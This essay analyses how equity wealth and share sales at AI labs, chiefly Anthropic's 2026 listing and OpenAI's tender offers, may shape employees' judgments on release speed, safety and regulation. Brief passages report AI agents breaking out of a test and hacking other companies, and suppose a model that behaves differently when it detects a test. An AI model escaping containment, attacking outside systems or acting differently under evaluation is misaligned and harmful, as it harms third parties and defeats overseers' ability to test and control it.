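# Equity Wealth and AI Researchers' Incentives on Speed and Safety

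## What lab employees own and when they can sell it

Many people who build the most capable AI models own part of their employer, and since 2025 that ownership has made many of them very rich. They also judge how fast to build, when a model is safe to release and what to tell the public about it. Observers disagree about whether the money biases those judgments toward speed, against regulation or toward silence, or gives employees the means to object.

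The companies in question, known in the field as labs, are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Like most young technology companies, OpenAI and Anthropic pay their staff partly in equity, meaning any ownership stake that an employee receives as pay. Equity lets a company compete for scarce staff without spending cash it needs for computing, and it ties employees' wealth to the company's. This raises the worry of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's own gain depends on a judgment that others trust them to make impartially. How closely employees' wealth is tied to the company's depends above all on when they come to own their stake and when they may sell it.

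### One grant, from award to sale

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. An option with an exercise price of $10 carries a gain of $40 if the share is worth $50, and no gain if the share is worth $8. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met set conditions, usually time served. The employee pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value as long as the share does. OpenAI long used its own form of award, the profit participation unit (PPU), a claim on future profits that staff held through a separate company. PPUs date from the years when OpenAI capped what its backers could earn. The company moved to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025. According to the personal-finance site SmartAsset, OpenAI's hiring materials now mention both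 RSUs and options but don't set a standard award.

Anthropic is the clearest example of how much a grant can grow. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. According to a New York Times analysis of the prospectus, reported in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million of stock once the options vest.

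Anthropic's 2024 options had an average exercise price of $1.30, according to a Reuters report on the filing in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). At that price, an imaginary engineer who joined in mid-November 2024 with such a grant, on $1 million of stock, would have received about 769,000 options. On the day she received them, she would have had the right to whatever those shares gained above $1.30, not a million dollars.

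Investors were already paying more than that. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article, lists the price per share at each funding round, adjusted for a September 2026 share split, and gives $3.00 for early 2024. The gap is normal because investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares with extra rights, while employees' options are on common shares, which appraisers value lower for tax purposes. Share prices in later rounds still give a fair idea of how the value of her grant grew.

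| Date | Price per share | Value of 769,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, 2024 | $1.30 (exercise price) | $1.0 million |
| Early 2025 | $5.61 | $4.3 million |
| Late summer 2025 | $14.10 | $10.8 million |
| Early 2026 | $25.91 | $19.9 million |
| Early summer 2026 | $58.90 | $45.3 million |
| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | $63.8 million |

Her gain is each figure less the $1 million she must pay to exercise. (The Times arrived at a slightly higher sum, presumably from a different average or share price.)

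The engineer owned none of her options when they were granted. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, as she continues to work for the company, and a cliff is the minimum service required before any of it vests. Many technology companies spread vesting over four years with a one-year cliff, according to SmartAsset. On that schedule, the engineer would have left with nothing if she had resigned after eleven months. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant, about 192,000 options, would have vested at once, and the rest would have followed in instalments. By the day of the listing she had served two years and owned half. The other half carried a gain of about $31 million at the listing price, and she would forfeit all of it by resigning that week, which is why people call this kind of pay golden handcuffs.

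Some AI labs have been moving away from the vesting cliff. OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported in December that the company had since dropped it for new hires. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. xAI had made a similar change a few months earlier. These changes make the first year less precarious, so a new employee who disagrees with her managers has a little less to lose. They don't reduce the much larger sum that an employee gives up by leaving in her second or third year.

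To turn a vested option into a share, an employee has to pay the exercise price, and for one common type of option American tax law treats the whole gain as income at that moment. In an example from SmartAsset, an employee exercises 10,000 options at $10 each when the shares are worth $50 each. She pays $100,000 for the shares and owes tax on a further $400,000, even though she hasn't sold anything. She could sell some shares to cover the bill if the company were listed, but shares in a private company may have no buyers, so an employee can be worth millions on paper and be short of cash. Until quite recently, most lab employees had only this paper wealth, which is the value of their holdings at the latest price, before sale and tax.

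### Sales while the companies were private

A private company can restrict who buys its shares, and the labs have done so. *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic warned buyers and sellers that it does not allow special purpose vehicles, funds that exist only to hold one company's shares, to buy its stock. Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the rule, because a legal fight could have delayed its listing and because some of these funds sign side contracts with authorised shareholders, which a company can hardly police. Ways round the restriction carried legal risk, though, and employees ordinarily sold their shares through tender offers, organised sales in which the company or its investors buy shares from employees at a set price.

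The company decides when a tender offer happens, how long someone must have worked there to take part, and how much each person may sell. It can also exclude former staff, a power that drew wide criticism during the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

Anthropic held its first employee share sale in May 2025 and bought the shares itself, spending several hundred million dollars in total. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at the $61.5 billion valuation of that March's funding round. Somebody who sold the full $2 million at the round's price of $5.61 a share gave up about 356,000 shares, which would have been worth nearly $30 million at the listing eighteen months later. That rise showed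 employees how much they could gain by keeping their shares.

In OpenAI's much larger sale of October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, about $11 million each on average, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Mint. Staff had to wait two years before they could sell, so this was the first chance for many who joined after the launch of ChatGPT. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million. OpenAI had tripled that cap from $10 million because investors asked for more stock, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* also reports. The planned buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025), published two months before the sale. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October, according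 to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

The $11 million average includes about 75 people who sold the maximum of $30 million each. Together they received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, which leaves an average of roughly $8 million for everyone else. The largest holders have far more than $30 million in equity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion, a thousand times the cap. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, has maintained that he holds no shares.) A tender like this one can make an engineer financially secure for life while barely reducing a founder's exposure to the share price.

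Anthropic's second sale came early in 2026. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, that outside investors were to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock at a valuation of about $350 billion. Anthropic had lowered the service requirement to one year, so the imaginary engineer, who had been too new for the 2025 buyback, would have qualified. After fifteen months she would have vested about 240,000 options, worth about $6 million at that round's price.

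Staff may well have sold less than the plan allowed. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that early employees and investors at the two labs had cashed out about $14 billion in the five years to June 2026. More than $9 billion of that went to OpenAI's employees, across at least eight sales. That leaves less than $5 billion for both of Anthropic's sales, which is below the planned size of the second sale alone. Many employees may have preferred to wait for the listing, or the two figures may cover different things.

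The most recent sale was at OpenAI in August 2026. This time the company itself bought the shares, spending about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) adds that former employees could sell too. With the earlier $9 billion, OpenAI staff have now drawn more than $16 billion in cash from their equity.

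So longer-serving lab employees were no longer rich only on paper, even before either company listed. Many newer staff still are, because people with less than a year or two of service couldn't sell in any of these sales, and a large part of the workforce at both labs is new.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering (IPO), selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The IPO was the largest on record and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other promised shares.

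The prospectus has the best figures available on what staff own. Khaleej Times reports that on 30 September 2026 holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, at an average exercise price of $2.91. Options from 2023 and before had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Prices this low make the options behave almost exactly like shares. If the stock halves, the holder's wealth falls by almost exactly half, but the stock would have to fall by more than 95 per cent before the average option had no gain left.

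Options are only part of what employees own. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a CNBC calculation, based on share counts in the filings, that employees held about $232 billion of stock at the $83 price, an average of roughly $44 million across some 5,300 staff. As a rough check, the prospectus allows non-founder directors, officers, employees, former employees and consultants to sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, or up to 315 million shares. The whole group would then hold about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83. The two figures are roughly consistent, since this group is wider than current staff. The comparison also suggests that the $232 billion leaves out the seven co-founders, whose stakes Weinberg puts at more than $20 billion each.

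The prospectus does not give individual holdings, so the published figures are modelled estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 non-founder employees hold at least $100 million each, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 5,100, or 96 per cent of the staff, hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million.

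| | Hill | Sacra |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | about 600 | no estimate cited |
| Over $10 million | up to 2,800 | no estimate cited |
| Over $1 million | about 5,100 | about 2,800 |
| What the estimate counts | equity of employees | vested equity before tax, current and former employees |

The number 2,800 appears in both estimates by coincidence, for a different threshold in each. Much of the gap probably comes from vesting. Sacra counts only vested equity, and most of Anthropic's staff joined too recently to have vested much, since the company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Sacra also used a valuation of $1.35 trillion, somewhat below the final one. Both firms had to guess when equity was awarded, how much had been sold and how many employees had left, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. If Hill's estimate is about right, the median employee holds a little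 over $10 million, about a quarter of the $44 million average. The median is the better figure for judging how equity might affect the typical employee.

A lock-up, the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares, traditionally lasts about 180 days. Anthropic chose to lift its restrictions in stages instead. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results in early 2027. If the limit applies to vested holdings, the engineer could sell about 38,000 shares on the first day, worth some $3.7 million at that day's closing price. About 95 per cent of her original grant stayed tied to Anthropic's stock because she could not yet sell it.

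For other holders, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists releases of up to 303 million shares each on 15 December and 5 January, up to 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February, and about 1.7 billion after the annual results. The founders wait longest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Most of their shares stay locked until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or the 365th day after the prospectus, whichever comes first, although they may transfer up to 29 per cent about six months earlier. In the offering itself, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold little more than one per cent of his stake, or 3.4 million shares for about $280 million according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

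Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the two early windows, most employees may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, named after a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule. In the plan, they specify in advance how many shares they will sell, at what price and on what date. They can set one up only in a five-day window around each quarter's results, and must then wait at least 30 days, or 60 for many employees, before the first sale. Companies normally ask this only of senior executives. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could let managers speak more freely with staff about sensitive matters, because nobody can trade on what they hear.

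The rule has a mixed effect on bias. An employee who learns of a serious safety problem cannot sell before the public finds out, so she has no reason to hide the problem until she has sold. But if she thinks a warning, a delayed release or a new law would lower the share price, she also knows she will bear the loss on most of what she owns, because she cannot sell first.

Those losses and gains have already been large. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17 and were down to $88.30 a day later. They closed below the listing price for the first time on 24 November and touched $73.85 on the 25th, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). They were back at about $106 by the 30th, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), and at around $120 by 3 December, 45 per cent above the listing price. In the eight days from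 the low to 3 December, the average employee's holding rose from about $39 million to about $63 million.

Anthropic's staff own a great deal of the company, but their shares give them little say in it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that they hold Class E stock, a special class with voting rights on only a narrow set of issues. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Any influence employees have on speed and safety therefore comes much more from their work and their willingness to speak out or leave than from their shares.

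### OpenAI, still private

OpenAI's employees are waiting for their company to go public. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its filing in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out going public that year. He called it an "ill-advised moment", given the work that safety and alignment required (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's debut, he said that OpenAI still planned to go public eventually (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

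The hope is now for 2027. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report from early December, describes OpenAI as under pressure to improve its finances first. Its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook for the quarter, and the company had reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round. That round still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, two and a half times the valuation at which staff sold shares in October 2025.

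Altman says he is waiting for safety reasons, and judging by the revenue figures, he may also have a commercial reason. Until OpenAI lists, its employees can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, on terms the company sets. They also have a stake in the next few quarters of growth, because a good listing price depends on it. Anthropic's employees had the same stake up to November 2026. They still have much of it, but they can now see the share price every day and know the dates when they can sell.

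### Google DeepMind and Meta

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta are also paid in shares, but Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, have been publicly traded for many years. Their staff receive RSUs in the parent company and can sell the shares soon after they vest, except during blackout periods before financial results, when large technology companies commonly forbid employees to trade. A DeepMind researcher doesn't have to wait for a tender offer or a listing, so she can sell each batch of shares as it arrives and put the proceeds into an index fund.

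Alphabet and Meta shares also depend less on any one AI model than Anthropic's do. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and also has a large cloud business, and Meta earns nearly all of its money from advertising. Anthropic's business is its models. A delayed model could well hurt Alphabet's or Meta's share price, but the rest of the company would keep earning money.

The contrast has limits. Meta offered some top researchers packages worth $300 million in 2025, according to Mint's summary of the Wall Street Journal. A researcher who would forfeit a large unvested part of such a package has reason to stay, even if she can easily sell the rest. Alphabet owns more than 5 per cent of Anthropic, so a DeepMind researcher who keeps her Alphabet stock also has a small stake in a rival lab. According to *Anthropic-Aktie*, Alphabet reported a gain of $99.0 billion on its holdings in other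 companies in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third.

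## How much the shares depend on speed and on regulation

People who worry about lab employees' equity assume that the shares would fall if the company slowed down or governments regulated it. They are often right, but how far the shares fall depends heavily on whether rivals slow down too, and some rules could make a leading lab worth more.

### The arithmetic of a delay

In principle, a share price reflects a company's expected future profits, discounted according to how far off they are. Investors value a future dollar less than a dollar today because they could earn a return on today's dollar in the meantime and because the future dollar may never arrive. At a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, compounded continuously, a dollar due in a year is worth about 86 cents now.

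Suppose every lab stops for six months, so that none gains on the others, and each lab's profits arrive six months late but otherwise unchanged. Every dollar of profit then loses the same fraction of its present value, 1 − e^(−rT), where r is the annual discount rate and T is the delay in years. With r = 0.15 and T = 0.5, the loss is about 7.2 per cent. The average Anthropic employee, with a stake of about $44 million at the listing price, would lose about $3.2 million. Someone with $10 million, which is closer to the median, would lose about $720,000.

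The 15 per cent rate is an assumption, and real safety delays may be much shorter than six months. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, gave the example of holding a model back for "a couple of months" of extra tests. The table shows the loss on a $44 million stake for other rates and delays.

| Assumed discount rate | Two months | Six months | One year |
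|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.7 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| 15% | $1.1 million | $3.2 million | $6.1 million |
| 25% | $1.8 million | $5.2 million | $9.7 million |

A real delay wouldn't postpone all of a lab's profits, because a lab that stops training new models can keep selling the ones it has. If half of the company's value came from sales that went ahead on schedule, the six-month loss at 15 per cent would fall to $1.6 million.

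Costs have the opposite effect, because many of them can't be postponed. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If costs take two-thirds of the company's revenue in the long run and none of them can be postponed, the revenue is worth three times as much as the profit. A 7 per cent loss in the value of the revenue then takes about 22 per cent off the value of the company, or $9.5 million off the average stake. That's an extreme case, since a lab could surely postpone some spending.

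A lab that slows down alone loses customers as well as time. If this reduced its value by 30 per cent, the average employee would lose $13.2 million, about four times as much as in the simple shared delay. The 30 per cent is also an assumption, and it is much less certain than the discount rate because it depends on how quickly customers switch and whether they come back. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a lab released nothing for six months, all its models would be at least that old, and models of that age now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

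Regulation can act like either kind of delay, depending on whom it binds. It can also favour large companies. For example, a testing rule that cost every developer $500 million a year would take less than one per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at the pace of the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026. A rival with annual revenue of $1 billion would lose half of it and might give up. Anthropic's shares could rise on news of the rule if the company stood to win some of the rival's customers, or would no longer have to cut prices to keep its own.

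Competition from cheaper models is one of the main threats to Anthropic's value. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A rule that made such models harder to sell in America would help Anthropic's shareholders, whether or not it improved safety.

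### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus supports much of this reasoning. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic conceded that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster than it does. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports from a draft that the company told investors new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic also said that safety work is expensive, has uncertain returns, and competes with computing and staff for limited funds.

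In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, as it has promised, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Thezvi sees an even stronger commitment to speed in the core business plan, which is to have AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

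On regulation, the filing covers new laws, and in it Anthropic also warned that its public positions on AI rules and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. This has partly happened already. The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models.

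A prospectus can't show how large any of these effects would be. Companies list many risks, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the IPO specialist Jay Ritter as saying that long lists are common, although 93 pages out of 335 is a lot. The founders also had reason to present caution as good business, and they told investors that they believe "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. So Anthropic's management has told its shareholders, who include its staff, that safety measures may cost them money, but also that it expects safety to be profitable.

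### What share prices show

Investors seem to value fast progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by how closely their shares follow AI developments and compares their returns around major model releases. After releases by five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the most AI-sensitive shares beat the least sensitive by 1.7 per cent over five trading days. After the usual statistical adjustments, the gap was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant. Most of these companies are not labs, so the result shows that investors expect new models to be good for business in general, but it is little evidence of how a late model would affect its maker.

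A rival's release comes closer to that question, because it leaves the other labs further behind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), examines what happened in July 2026 when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Over the next two days, shares in two competing Chinese labs fell sharply, Zhipu by 35.1 per cent and MiniMax by 17.1 per cent. Futures on Anthropic and OpenAI, which then traded only on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell 1.8 and 5.0 per cent.

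On a stake of $44 million, falls of that size would cost between $0.8 million and $15.4 million. The 30 per cent fall assumed for a lone delay is therefore possible, but it is near the top of the range, where the falls are those of smaller labs with weaker defences. Taboga warns that chip stocks were falling at the same time and that the war between the US and Iran had flared up again, so the falls don't measure the effect of Kimi K3 alone. Facing a single new competitor also differs from going six months without a product.

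The best evidence on how a slowdown shared by all labs would affect share prices comes from one day, Monday 14 September 2026. Over the weekend, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Chipmakers fell sharply that morning, but Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, found that some of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose, with Alphabet up almost 2 per cent and Microsoft 1.6 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had.

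Luria's argument applies less well to Anthropic, which rents most of its computing under long contracts and can't simply stop paying. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares that day, so nobody can check the argument directly against their share prices. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), but Altman had just ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank in its own right. Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI, rose.

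Other news may also have affected share prices that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Shares also recovered some of their losses by the close. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) gives a loss of 3.3 per cent for Nvidia and only 0.5 per cent for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq. Investors may not have believed the slowdown would happen at all. Luria didn't, because no lab had announced a halt to training. Dan Ives, another analyst, expected Meta and others to use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. A slowdown that only some labs join would cost those labs much more than a delay shared by all.

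### Regulation and share prices

Studies of regulation mostly look at companies that use or sell AI, since until recently no leading Western lab had publicly traded shares. They don't find that rules are always bad for business. The International Monetary Fund paper *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026) examines the days around the European Commission's April 2021 proposal of the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff did better than others on the announcement. The paper's explanation is that experience with European regulators helps a company cope with new rules. Such companies also increased the European share of their sales where their competitors had less of a presence. This fits the case in which a rule helps those best able to comply.

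Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and measured how strongly each company's shares responded to different kinds of news. Only one kind mattered reliably for returns. It was labeled "misinformation", but its peaks came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets this news as making policy clearer, and thinks some companies, especially those that invest heavily, do relatively well when that happens. If that's right, a lab planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars might gain from settled rules, even strict ones. However, the study covers the broad market, and Shen inferred the link to clarity from the news peaks without testing it directly.

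Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent while the ban lasted. These were mostly potential users of the technology. A lab's loss would depend on how much of its business the ban covered.

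Luria also suspects that the largest labs see an advantage in regulation. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown big enough to encourage and shape rules, and that they could prevent competition that way. From outside, support for regulation would look the same if it came from sincere fear. An employee's shares therefore bias her against rules that bind her own lab more than its rivals, but may bias her toward rules that bind the rivals more.

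### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 finally gave a leading lab a daily share price, but its first weeks of trading provide almost no evidence of how safety affects that price. On 20 November, its second day of trading, the stock closed 9 per cent down. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributes the fall to a wider retreat from AI stocks, as investors worried about weak returns on AI spending, political obstacles to data centres and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* also cites the Democratic victory in the midterm elections, which investors expected to change AI regulation and complicate approvals for data centres. Nobody has separated the election's effect on the stock from that of the other worries.

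When Anthropic's stock first closed below its listing price on 24 November, analysts in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* blamed general doubts about AI and the large number of new shares on the market. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions rising interest rates and competition from open models. It also quotes the analyst Fiona Cincotta, who said building data centres more slowly would slow Anthropic's development and so reduce its future revenue and value. She was talking about a shortage of computing, but the same reasoning applies to a delay for safety.

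The fall on 20 November cost the average employee about $4.7 million on paper, more than the $3.2 million that a shared six-month delay would cost on the assumptions above. An employee who supported a short delay might worry beforehand about losing money, but with daily swings of this size, she could hardly tell afterwards whether the delay had cost her anything.

### Labs that slowed down anyway

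OpenAI held back several times in 2026, although it had strong financial reasons not to, since it was preparing to list and to raise money at a higher valuation. It paused the training of new models after a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies, but had resumed by mid-September. At the end of that month it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) and Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article that names the model. If financial interests always decided such questions, OpenAI would probably have released it.

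OpenAI's valuation still rose 47 per cent, from $852 billion at its August purchase of employees' shares to $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. The pauses may nevertheless have cost OpenAI revenue, which stalled in the months when GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on sale. Anthropic had released the well-received Opus 5.5 in September, so some customers may have switched, as would be expected when one company delays alone. Price cuts could explain the flat revenue just as well. Releasing a model that had failed its safety tests could also have damaged OpenAI shortly before a listing, so its shareholders may have had good commercial reasons to hold the model back.

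Anthropic has promised restraint but has given up less so far. At the listing ceremony, Amodei pledged to pace the training and deployment of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they're safe and under human control. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he compared this to driving at 90 miles an hour when one could drive at 200. The article also reports a finding by Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

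Investors asked for seven times as many shares as were on offer, more than two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Either they didn't mind a slowdown or they didn't expect it to cost them much. They had reason to expect a low cost, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Dagens PS reports that the company said its call for a slower pace applied to future models that could fully automate AI research. The pledge will really test the patience of shareholders and employees only when Anthropic has such a model and a rival is about to release one too.

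### What an accident would cost

Shareholders also lose money when a lab moves too fast. Anthropic told investors that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify" it at great expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic also expects that people harmed by its models could sue. Many of its largest business customers have no long contracts, so they can leave quickly if they stop trusting it.

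Suppose an accident would halve the company's value and a delay would remove the risk completely. A shared two-month delay, which costs 2.5 per cent at the 15 per cent discount rate, is then worthwhile for a shareholder if the chance of an accident is at least 5 per cent. The minimum chance rises to 14 per cent for a shared six-month delay, and to 60 per cent for a lone delay that costs 30 per cent of the company's value. Shares therefore give an employee some reason to support a short pause that everyone observes, but a strong reason to resist a long pause by her lab alone.

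An accident at one lab can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" and damage the whole industry. A lab that takes extra care therefore pays for all of it, while its competitors share the benefit. Its employees have a financial reason to want binding safety rules for other labs, even if they would rather not have those rules applied to their own.

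The share price leaves out most of the harm that an accident would do to other people, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's stock and bonds would do equally well if AI killed everyone, so investors have no reason to price that outcome into either. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. An employee who agrees with him has a very strong reason to want a slower pace, but the share price doesn't reflect that reason.

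## What theory predicts equity will do to judgment, speech and staying

If a lab's share price falls when the lab slows down, employees who hold equity have a reason to prefer speed, though they won't always act on it. Suppose the imaginary engineer runs the last tests before a release, and one result suggests that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Her stock options could affect her response in four ways. She might believe the result but skip the follow-up that would delay the launch. She might persuade herself that the result is a fluke. She might take it seriously but keep quiet. Or she might want to resign over it but stay until more of her options vest.

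Each of these effects should produce a different pattern. If equity changes choices at work, staff with large stakes should approve releases sooner than colleagues who own little and have seen the same evidence. If it changes beliefs, they should give lower estimates of the danger even in private, when they gain nothing by understating it. If it only keeps them quiet, they should express more worry anonymously than under their own names, and become more critical after they have left and sold their shares. If it keeps them in their jobs, resignations should cluster after vesting dates and share sales.

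### Choices at work

An employee who works harder puts in all the extra effort but shares the gain with every other shareholder. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it makes shares a weak incentive in a large company. In an article for Stanford's business school, Chang (2001) gives the example of a new graduate at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of value for shareholders but might receive less than a dollar through his options.

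Lab employees own far more than that graduate does. The average Anthropic employee's $44 million stake is about 1/34,000 of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so she would earn $29 by adding the same $1 million of value. If she added $100 million, which would be extraordinary for one person, she would earn about $2,900.

Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, asked when such weak incentives would be worth their cost. They assumed that each of 216 companies had given its middle managers the most profitable size of option grant, then worked out how much extra output the grant must have produced. At one very large company, a manager held about a millionth of the shares. For her grant to make sense as an incentive, she would have had to produce $63,500 more each year through extra effort that cost her about two cents, while the risk of holding the options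 cost her $22,600. Oyer and Schaefer found this implausible, because a company that could gain so much from so little effort would surely find a cheaper way to get it. In an early abstract, they called the incentive trivial for everyone below the top executives in any firm with about ten or more workers.

They allowed that options can still work as an incentive if employees can take actions that greatly change the company's value, require very little of the employee and are extremely hard for the company to observe. Some safety work fits that description well. The engineer can decide in a minute whether an odd result deserves another week of checks. Her decision may matter greatly to the company, and her managers may never learn that she had a choice.

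Suppose holding back a release would cost Anthropic 1 per cent of its value, or $15 billion. An average employee who could hold it back on her own would lose $440,000 by doing so. If she had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the decision, her expected loss would be $440, which is too little to influence anybody on her salary. A co-founder with $20 billion of stock and the power to decide would lose $200 million. If money affects choices directly, it should do so mainly among the few people who approve releases, set safety thresholds or run the decisive tests.

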